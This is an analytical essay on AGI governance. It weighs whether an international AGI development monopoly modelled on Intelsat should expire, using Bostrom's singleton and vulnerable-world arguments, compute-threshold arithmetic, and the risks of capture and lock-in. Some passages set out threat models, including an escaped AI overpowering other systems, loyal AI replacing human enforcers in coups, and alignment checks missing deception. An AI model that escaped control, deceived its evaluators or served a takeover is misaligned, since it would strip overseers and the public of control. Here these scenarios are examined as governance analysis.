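William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, included a draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" in an appendix to a January 2026 note. The treaty is "the basis of an interim arrangement", and its members must settle definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

Which date applies depends on whether AGI arrives before 2040.

| AGI arrives in | Five years later | Deadline | Time left for talks after AGI |
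|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2035 | 5 years |
| 2040 | 2045 | 2045 | 5 years |
| 2043 | 2048 | 2045 | 2 years |
| Not by 2045 | – | 2045 | None |

The fixed date prevents members from extending the interim arrangement indefinitely by denying that AGI has arrived. Members might well disagree about whether it has. The draft's test for AGI covers cost as well as ability, and an expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when a system has passed it. MacAskill does not say who appoints the committee, or whether one member can demand a ruling.

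The definition of AGI could move the deadline by years. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, defines AGI as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. It has no cost test and leaves out physical work. A system that matched the best lawyers and programmers but cost more to run than they do, or couldn't do physical work, might start the five-year period under the 2025 definition but not under the 2026 one. The treaty's clause also refers to "the development of AGI" without specifying who develops it, so on a plain reading, a secret project in a country outside the agreement could start the period for everyone in it.

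MacAskill's clause obliges the members to renegotiate and agree on something, whereas an expiry clause would end the exclusive right on its date even if they did nothing. The members could comply by signing a definitive treaty that makes the monopoly permanent, opening frontier development to licensed companies, or sharing it among several national projects. The draft leaves their position unclear if they agree on nothing. One government could argue that the interim rules continue until something replaces them, and another that the arrangement no longer binds anyone because the members missed the deadline.

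The members who gain most from the interim terms would also have a large say in what replaces them. Amending the treaty is a major decision, which the United States could block alone. The draft doesn't specify whether adopting definitive arrangements counts as an amendment. If it does, the United States could block any replacement that weakened its position, and it would have the advantage in the dispute if the interim rules then stayed in force.

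MacAskill says the note is unfinished and its specifics are almost certainly wrong, so the gaps may not be deliberate. His reasons for wanting an interim treaty are clearer. One of his criteria for a good project is that, where possible, it "avoids locking in major decisions". Governments would probably sign in a hurry, after some event had suddenly changed their minds about AI, so the terms should be reviewed later. The timing may be a weak point. The project is supposed to continue from AGI to superintelligence, and if it got there within a year or two, the review could come after superintelligence had been built.

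### The satellites behind the plan

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States led in communications satellites. According to Forethought's history, the US government wanted a quick win in the space race and wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. It also wanted to avoid a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which it expected to serve only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global system with other nations.

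The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the United States needed the support of at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, this requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe on its own could delay a launch but not prevent it.

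The 1964 agreement was made interim because the United States wanted to negotiate quickly with a small group. It got favorable terms by promising to reopen them, though it expected the later terms to be worse for it. The other governments had little leverage. Some European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they didn't have the technology. A temporary bad deal was easier for the other governments to accept than a lasting one.

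MacAskill's draft sets only a deadline for renegotiation, while the 1964 Intelsat agreements also set out the process and conditions for the result. They required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the options, which it did in December 1968, and the American government to convene the talks. The result had to keep the commitment to a single global system, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (the body that coordinates telecommunications between states), protect the signatories' investments, and give every party a part in setting policy.

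US-led talks opened in February 1969, and a committee met three times that year to reduce the number of competing proposals. At a second conference in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise that looked promising enough for a working group to turn it into a text. The final conference agreed on the wording in May 1971. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

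That process took four years from the first conference to a treaty in force, among allies and over a technology that already worked. At the same pace, the members of an AI project that reached AGI in 2030 would have to open talks by 2031 to meet their 2035 deadline. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would need to have started in 2041, two years before it existed. Talks on an AI project would also cover a harder subject, probably among more suspicious parties. Members who took the five-year clause seriously would start preparing long before AGI.

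The United States made concessions in the definitive agreements, which capped its vote at 40% however much it used the system and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over a transition that ended in 1979. The United States had also wanted to keep the interim rule against separate regional systems. The new text still referred to a single global system, but it included a procedure for setting up others.

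This is evidence that a dominant country can keep a promise to renegotiate and accept less than a majority of the votes. How much it shows about AI depends on what the United States was giving up. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing, so Washington had most of the prestige it had wanted. A smaller vote reduced its control over contracts and prices, but the US armed forces had their own satellites, and no ally could use its added votes in Intelsat to threaten the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the stakes are higher for AGI but still think Intelsat is a useful model. It probably is one for getting a group of governments to sign quickly, but a single case from telecommunications is weak evidence about whether the strongest member would hand back control of AGI after five years.

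### How Intelsat lost its near-monopoly

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade, and no clause ended it. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Domestic satellite systems began to compete in the 1970s, and regional ones, including those of Europe and the Arab states, followed in the 1980s. In the 1990s fiber-optic cables took over ordinary telephone calls between fixed points, and Intelsat turned to other services, especially for places without cables.

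Competition forced the satellite organization to cut prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination meant it had to cut them in poor countries too, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. The rich countries no longer saw much reason to support it, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less need to use satellites to win friends. The organization became a private company in 2001.

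An AI monopoly could not fade as Intelsat did, because its founding rule would block the same kinds of change. Intelsat could tolerate Intersputnik because a second satellite network did little harm, but an AI treaty would exist to prevent a second laboratory from training AI above the limit. If someone found a cheaper way to get the same capability, as fiber-optic cables were for Intelsat, Forethought's project would have a reason to lower its compute threshold and so widen its control. Intelsat also never covered military satellites, whereas an AI monopoly that exempted armies would be hard to take seriously.

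The clause that lets members train above the limit with the project's approval is the closest equivalent to Intelsat's procedure for separate systems. If the project approved more and more outside training as safety methods improved, the monopoly could shrink without a new treaty. But the project would control the pace, and the clause bars outside models that could meaningfully automate AI research. Ending exclusivity completely would require a decision by the members, which Intelsat's members never had to make.

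### Newer plans without a sole developer

Two plans from 2026 seek extra time or common control without a planned end to a monopoly. The first is Plan A, a scenario by AI Futures Project, the group known for *AI 2027*. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and the plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

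Another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained in the interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that under Plan A each country regulates its own companies, with no single global regulator. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the arrangement depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China, along with radical transparency from AI developers and wide access to AI. The year 2040 is therefore when superintelligence arrives in the scenario, and the date has no legal effect on who may build it.

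Plan A shows that a government can want a ten-year delay without wanting a monopoly. If the slowdown works, nobody has to dismantle a powerful international body afterward. The drawback is that many developers remain close to the frontier, and each of them could speed up if the agreement broke down. A reader of the announcement doubted that governments would tolerate this for long, arguing that politicians would take over the companies if they came to believe that superintelligence was near and as dangerous as the authors think. This is speculation, but it describes how a plan with several developers could become one with very few, with no written terms for how long that should last.

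*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) is closer to a monopoly. An international organization would control computing resources and monitor AI development, and nobody could build or run AI beyond agreed thresholds outside the monitored system. Each state would keep its own power to stop dangerous activity, through off-switches shared with other states or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. This is meant to guard against tyranny by the organization or by any state. The proposal describes the result as a more desirable equilibrium, which suggests that the arrangement is meant to last, though the thresholds would change with conditions. MacAskill's draft sets a date for members to reconsider, but under this plan a government that distrusted the organization could interfere at any time.

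## Why some argue that control must be permanent

The plans that name no end date give little argument for leaving one out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the steps of such an argument in two papers on technology and world order, though neither concludes that one body should control AI forever. Applied to superhuman AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Superhuman AI stays dangerous whoever builds it later.
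2. People cannot unlearn how to build it.
3. One failure anywhere may be irreversible.
4. Only a single authority at the highest level can prevent every such failure.
5. So that authority's control must never lapse.

Anyone who accepts the first four statements has a reason to reject every end condition, whether a date, a finding of safety or a scheduled renegotiation.

### A single authority and a vulnerable world

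*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and would effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone shared and that enforced itself. Each could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that it "might be perpetually stable".

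Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why people might want one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

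- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

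Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger policing and global governance, warns readers not to assume they are small, and gives no overall judgment. People often overlook these caveats. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a specific kind of black ball, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious release.

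### Would later developers still be dangerous?

Superhuman AI could cause a disaster in several ways, and better safety methods would help with some more than others. Bostrom distinguishes technologies with a hidden flaw, which even careful, well-coordinated people would deploy in good faith, from technologies that give powerful actors an incentive to do something destructive. He puts an AI race in the second group, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful. He also describes technologies that let almost anyone cause mass destruction.

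A reliable alignment method would remove many of the hidden flaws. If it added little burden, it would also ease the race, since developers would gain little by skipping it. But it would not stop a group that wanted a destructive system, because the aligned AI would faithfully pursue that group's aims. So later developers would not all be equally dangerous, and the first premise holds mainly for deliberate misuse.

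Defenses might deal with misuse. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close when technology makes preventing unacceptable damage reasonably affordable. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or soon after. This would not be enough if protection were much harder to develop than the dangerous technology. It would also fail if attackers kept the advantage even when technology had advanced about as far as it can, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

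Nobody knows which case describes superhuman AI. Lawful developers would at least have far more computing power than a hidden rival. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the effective compute of the largest training runs grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies annual growth of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better algorithms, then rounds down. A hidden rival with a fixed stock of chips would gain only from better algorithms, so the gap would grow nearly fourfold a year. That would help a defender who needs to find software flaws before an attacker does. It would help less against an engineered disease, because the attacker needs only one release and the defender has to protect everyone.

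### Knowledge that stays

Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would have led dismissed students to wonder about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Even if the resulting wars had destroyed industry, the danger would have returned once people learned to make sheet glass and generators again.

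The premise that advances in AI are hard to reverse is the best supported of the premises, and it covers finished models as well as methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written at MIRI, classes both algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk drive, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy was left.

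However, knowing how to build something is different from being able to build it. An atomic bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Decades after the basic physics became public, only nine states have the bomb, and experts do not believe that any non-state group has ever had one. For AI, the comparable constraint would have to be chips, so the argument for permanent control depends partly on how long chips remain a bottleneck.

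### One failure

Bostrom accepts a weaker third premise, in which the harm need not be irreversible. He notes that a more destructive kind of incident can threaten civilization even if it is harder to cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could make a pathogen in that time that killed billions after one release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

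An illegal AI project could resemble either the bomb or the pathogen. A system that helped its makers rob banks would be more like the bomb, and the police could deal with it afterward. A system that escaped and overpowered every other AI would be more like the pathogen. Only the possibility of this second kind of system justifies a policy of preventing every violation everywhere.

Small annual risks add up, which strengthens the case for permanent control. If lifting controls brought a 1% chance of irreversible disaster each year, the total chance would be about 10% after ten years and 63% after a century. Even a 0.1% annual chance would add up to nearly 10% over a century. So a low annual risk doesn't justify letting control lapse if the risk continues indefinitely. The same arithmetic applies to the risk that the controlling authority becomes tyrannical, which is one of the main reasons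 for wanting control to end.

### Does it take a single authority?

Bostrom argues that protecting against any black ball people might invent would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He allows that narrower measures can deal with part of the danger. For example, a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else would need to own the machines.

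An authority over AI would need far fewer powers than Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes. It would have to inspect data centers and stop illegal training, but it could leave taxes and borders alone. However, it would also have to prevail against the United States or China if either broke the rules. A body strong enough to do that might be hard to distinguish from a singleton, whatever powers its charter gave it.

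Bostrom acknowledges that independent states successfully addressed ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, so history does not show that only a single authority can solve such problems. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. States without a common superior have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but he cites one estimate that the two superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding one, along with scholars who think the probability of war was always very low. If control of AI must never fail, no treaty offers a reassuring precedent.

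The premise also leaves open who the authority should be. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The case for an international body therefore needs further reasons, such as fairness or legitimacy.

Bostrom's best argument against letting control lapse is that governments that dismantled their inspection system would probably be too late to rebuild it when needed. International agreements can take decades, whereas a newly discovered danger might leave only days or hours to respond. But he also suggests that states could build such capabilities in advance without using them fully. An AI treaty could do something similar by ending one body's sole right to develop AI while keeping the chip registers, the inspectors and a standing power to reimpose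 the ban. Bostrom warns that a surveillance system on standby carries a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone else might one day activate it.

### Policing AI and building it

None of the five statements requires the authority to build anything. Bostrom describes two ways a global institution could prevent a nuclear first strike. It could order every state to dismantle its weapons and send in inspectors, or it could also keep an arsenal as a buffer against any state that broke the ban. For AI, inspection alone would amount to a prohibition, which a later section compares with a monopoly, and adding an arsenal would correspond to having a sole developer. A singleton need not do much either. Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that people would barely notice.

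The best reason for an international authority to develop frontier AI itself is to keep a lead over illegal projects. If one of them produced a superhuman AI, an authority without its own might be unable to respond. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed letting an international atomic authority research bombs for a related reason.

An authority that also developed frontier models would make its own policing harder. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors who want to prevent training can therefore concentrate on large clusters. Once a dangerous model exists, they also have to worry about every small cluster that could run a stolen copy. The authority's own laboratory would be the most likely source of that model.

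Outsiders might not even need to steal the authority's AI. They could use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using about 3% of its training compute. If the authority let the public use its superhuman AI, potential violators could train their own models on its outputs, unless the authority could detect and block that use.

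The first premise also raises a problem for a permanent sole developer, because if superhuman AI is dangerous whoever builds it, it is dangerous when the authority builds it. Supporters of a sole developer have to add that one careful body without rivals could safely build what nobody else could. That is plausible for the dangers that come from racing, since a monopoly has nobody to race, but much less plausible for hidden flaws, which even careful people miss. The argument thus supports permanent enforcement fairly directly, but it supports a permanent sole developer only with this extra premise.

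### How falling compute needs burden a lasting ban

Permanent enforcement would have to keep working while dangerous AI took less and less computation to train. Suppose some ability takes 10^24 operations to train today, which is the limit Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. If better methods cut this requirement to a third every year, the ability would take about 1.7 × 10^19 operations after ten years.

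Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. A chip running at that speed would take about 32 years to do the original training run. After ten years of threefold annual improvements, it would finish in under five hours. Finishing within a month would take about 386 such chips at the start, 14 after three years and 2 after five.

Even Forethought's limit of 10^27 would not help for long, because at a threefold annual rate a thousandfold margin lasts a little over six years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also has chips improving, with a dollar of hardware able to do about 1.3 times as much each year. At the two rates together, a training run costing $10 million at the start would cost about $12 after ten years.

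The threefold rate is rounded from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* fits a statistical model to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more data and larger models. It estimates that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. After ten years at the central estimate, the run would take about 14 hours on the single chip. It would take 9 seconds at the fast end of the interval and 35 days at the slow end.

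Other estimates vary much more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress than earlier work but called the results broadly consistent. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, found a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It measured how quickly developers matched an ability that someone else had already reached, which is the relevant rate for a violator who trails a monopoly. Epoch AI lists estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The newsletter's author, who helped lead the 2024 study, now says a critic's objection could mean the true rate is as much as nine times slower than he estimated.

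| Fall in compute needed each year | Operations needed after ten years | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 12 years |
| 2 times | 9.8 × 10^20 | 11 days |
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10^19 | under 5 hours |
| 10 times | 10^14 | a tenth of a second |

These ten-year figures are only illustrations, because tenfold progress would have to slow down well before the ten years were up. Training takes roughly six operations per model parameter for each token (a piece of a word) in the data. With the 10^14 operations in the last row, a model with a billion parameters could train on only about 17,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and could hardly learn a dangerous ability from so little text.

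A ban might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to methods that depend on scale, which leaves about 2.6-fold for everything else. If a ban kept every run small, violators would get less from such methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that progress comes in rare jumps. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made up 72% of the gains the paper measured at 2023 levels of compute. Under a ban, another such jump might not come for decades, or it might come in the second year and halve the inspectors' margin several times.

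However, researchers can make many discoveries with little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them even under a limit of eight H100 chips. That half may account for much less than half of the total gain, so such a limit might still slow progress. Barnett concludes, however, that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

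### Whether controls could tighten too

Inspectors can adapt as training gets cheaper. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a register of chips alongside a compute limit that falls over time. Barnett points out that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. States could bring all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centers, limit the memory of any cluster outside them, and ask internet providers to look for the traffic of training runs split among several sites. As a last resort, states could disconnect their chips and let rivals verify that they had done so.

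Monitoring also gets cheaper. Bostrom calculates that if it cost about $140 a year to watch one person continuously, watching everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He uses this figure to show what may soon be feasible, in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon." For an AI ban, this suggests that the obstacle might be intrusion rather than money, since inspectors would have to enter more private places as clusters shrink. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably stop being feasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

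He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research, ideally only work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors could regularly interview leading researchers, who are few enough that a government would struggle to recruit many in secret. Under a permanent ban, these restrictions on a branch of computer science would also be permanent. Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, but that giving up particularly dangerous lines of research can make sense. The restrictions would also be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, and an authority that kept developing frontier AI would probably be the first to build such systems.

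## The case for ending the monopoly

The monopoly would have dangers of its own, and like the dangers from other developers that are used to justify permanent control, they would add up for as long as it lasted. Critics worry that someone could capture the body, or that it could lock in one set of values and mistakes. They also worry that it would shut out people with better methods, grow slow, and lose public acceptance once the emergency had passed. Some of these worries are stronger than others, and some are better reasons to reform the body than to end it.

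### Capture

Anyone who gained control of the only frontier AI project, such as a member government or the project's own managers, could dominate everyone else. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed this danger more generally in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. In a passage he reposted on Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, which might be worse than the threat it was meant to stop.

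Totalitarian governments have not lasted long so far. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese ones became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. In draft extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan traced this to succession. A regime needs successors who believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must either expose those successors to outside influences, which weaken their belief, or fall behind. A world government would have no freer neighbors, so he considered movement toward one the great political danger.

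His argument applies only partly to an AI monopoly, whose members would keep their own elections, courts and armies. But AI could weaken another check on rulers, their dependence on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that AI systems aligned with a regime could do their work instead.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, likewise warns that automated propaganda, policing and military force could make coups easier. He adds that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. An AI monopoly would need similar secrecy to protect its model weights, and that secrecy would make it harder for legislators to notice a coup plot.

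Readers of Caplan's extracts disagreed about whether a constitution could prevent such abuse. One argued that governments already ignore written limits and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave. Another replied that a would-be despot in a planned world federation would lack the foreign enemy that despots use to justify emergency powers. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". A country that disliked the monopoly's AI would have a similar problem, since no rival could sell it anything as good.

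Even after the monopoly ended, someone could capture one of the companies or governments building frontier AI. Forethought expects a coalition to be safer than a single democracy, since each member fears the others and will demand checks, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AGI could produce either a "despotic Leviathan", a state with overwhelming powers of surveillance, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that cannot govern because private groups have become too capable. Opening up development would make despotism by the monopoly less likely, but could make countries harder to govern.

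With many developers, capture would probably happen more often but do less damage each time, because the other developers could resist. That trade-off is good only if no single developer can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. If one could, ending the monopoly would mostly increase the number of developers from which a takeover might start.

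### Lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the long-term future locked in when notable uncertainty about it gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. They argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technically possible for almost any set of values. An institution could store whole artificial minds that understood its founding aims, keep enough backups to make errors extremely rare, and consult fresh copies whenever a new situation came up. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a Forethought post, compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

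Finnveden and colleagues also list what has destabilized governments in the past, and why each cause might stop working.

| Past cause of change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Military defeat ended Hitler's rule | A unified world would have no outside powers |
| Aging and death | New leaders softened Soviet and Chinese rule | AI systems need not die, and medicine might end human aging |
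| New technology that favors new values | Printing helped spread Protestantism | A body that already dominated could absorb the change |
| Rebellion from within | Armies launch or permit coups | Loyal AI systems could replace human supporters |

The evidence on leaders' deaths is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist states, but Finnveden and colleagues also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without aging.

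Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-based institution and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They argue that this is feasible, assuming a solution to alignment, but give little attention to how likely it is. Still, a permanent monopoly that built AGI and had the major powers as members would come close to meeting their conditions.

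A monopoly with no end date could become permanent even if the body running it never intended that at the start and its members never voted on it. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could invest in a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, and never reach a clear moment at which its values became fixed. A scheduled review would force the members to decide whether the monopoly should be permanent while they could still end it.

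Even a monopoly that wanted to leave questions about values open would have to choose some values for its models. Forethought's draft treaty would require a two-thirds vote for constraints on the "model spec", the document that sets out how a model should behave. The draft's example is a rule against loyalty to any one country or person. The members' choices, including any mistakes, would shape the most capable AI available to every country. Separate developers would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones.

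Supporters of permanence can reply that some lock-in is desirable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to enshrine basic human rights, and that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. They favor institutions that resist all changes except those from endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A permanent monopoly with a workable amendment procedure could fit that description.

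A deadline might also make lock-in more likely. A government that expected to lose control of the project in 2045 would have a reason to secure its position before then. Members could weaken that incentive, but not remove it, by gradually reducing the government's share of the votes, as the United States accepted in Intelsat.

### Lost competition

A monopoly's customers could not switch to a better product. Forethought lists less innovation as one disadvantage of an international project compared with regulated private companies. Bostrom notes that if AGI is basically another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. Supporters of a monopoly reject that premise and may see slower frontier progress as a benefit.

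The loss of rival safety research is harder to dismiss. Suppose the monopoly's researchers settle on one method of checking whether a model is aligned, and it misses a certain kind of deception. With several developers, another laboratory might use a different method and catch it. If three methods each missed a given flaw 10% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time.

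That figure overstates the benefit, because researchers read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. A monopoly could also run competing teams, and Forethought's draft lets the project hire more than one company. But a monopoly would struggle to reproduce a rival with a reason to publicize the monopoly's failures. If all the experts on frontier models worked for one employer, a researcher who thought its method was unsound would have few places to go. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would make this worse.

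*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a post on the blog *Bayesian Investor*, reports a claim from Caplan's chapter that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. An AI monopoly could have the same strengths and weaknesses without being totalitarian. It could stop a training run faster than a dozen companies could agree to stop theirs, but only after somebody inside had recognized the danger.

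This is a good argument for outside scrutiny but a weaker one for letting outsiders build frontier AI, since members could give independent researchers access to the monopoly's models and protect those who publish bad news. But some alignment problems may only show up while a model is being trained, and outside reviewers would see them late or not at all.

### Bureaucracy

Bostrom writes that international organizations are often slow and may be unable to run a globally competitive AGI project. He adds that, as far as the public knows, no international body or national government operates a frontier AGI effort. An international staff would also make it harder to prevent espionage, which is not a concern in ordinary physics research, especially if some employees had diplomatic protection.

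Slow decision-making matters most when the project has competitors. Forethought fears that an international project might fall behind them, but an enforced ban would leave it with no competitors. Some delay is also acceptable in a body whose purpose is to proceed carefully. The remaining danger is incompetence, which Forethought thinks could itself lead to an AI takeover. Bostrom compares managing a rapid intelligence explosion to a military campaign, which depends on commanders who can use their judgment. A board of governors might take weeks to approve a shutdown that should happen within an hour.

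Incentives would be a longer-term problem, because the monopoly's staff would be judging their own case, like the agency in Miotti's draft treaty. A body that had to win renewal every ten years would have more reason to show results, but also a reason to hide an accident shortly before a renewal decision. Independent inspectors would therefore be at least as important as the expiry date.

### Legitimacy after the emergency

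People accept powers in an emergency that they would reject in normal times, and Forethought's plan partly depends on this. Forethought chose nine founding countries because they share intelligence or supply the chip industry, and it calls this choice unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It defends the choice by arguing that no other meaningful international control may be feasible. The United States would hold 52% of the votes with about 4.2% of the world's people. Governments might tolerate that for a few years if they feared an AI takeover, but it would be much harder to defend in 2060 to a country that had never had a chance to become a founder.

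Caplan is also suspicious of emergencies because he thinks few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. In his view, moderation and inaction are underrated. He has a point about the wars on poverty that ended in famine, but he takes the problem of nuclear war seriously himself, and nobody can check afterward whether a disaster that did not happen was a real threat.

Public support for the monopoly could decline even if the danger had not. If the monopoly prevented every disaster, people might forget why they had wanted it. Members could restore its legitimacy without ending it, by admitting more countries and redistributing votes. Declining support is therefore a stronger argument for renegotiating the terms than for letting others build frontier AI.

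### Why most of the gains may come early

A monopoly could be worth having for a short time but not worth keeping. Forethought thinks most of the gains come from holding a monopoly on developing AGI and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly gives the developer breathing space during an intelligence explosion. The developer could pause for a few months, bring forward the uses of AI that matter less for military and economic power, ban some dangerous uses, and protect the model weights more easily than several companies could.

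The value of a pause depends on how fast AI would otherwise be improving. Forethought mentions the possibility that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, which at a steady pace would be an eighteenfold gain every three months. A three-month pause would then hold back as much progress as a pause of about two years and seven months at the threefold annual rate used earlier for ordinary progress. Once the explosion was over and progress had slowed, each month of delay would be worth much less, but the risks of capture and lock-in would remain.

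This is the best argument for a transitional monopoly. It assumes that most of the danger lies in the transition, so that a world that gets through it with aligned AI can handle later developers. That depends on whether defenses against misuse would have caught up with attackers by then. The argument also assumes that researchers can solve alignment in the time available. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that an adequate solution is achievable "given sufficient time and effort", but a monopoly designed to last a few years might end before researchers found one.

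A single company or country with a large enough lead could also pause, so breathing space does not require an international body. Forethought prefers an international project because it would constrain the leading country, at least on major decisions.

### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom suggests that governments might not need a monopoly. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host country, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies, promise not to seize them and encourage even rival powers to invest. He calls this basically the status quo, with wider ownership and firmer guarantees.

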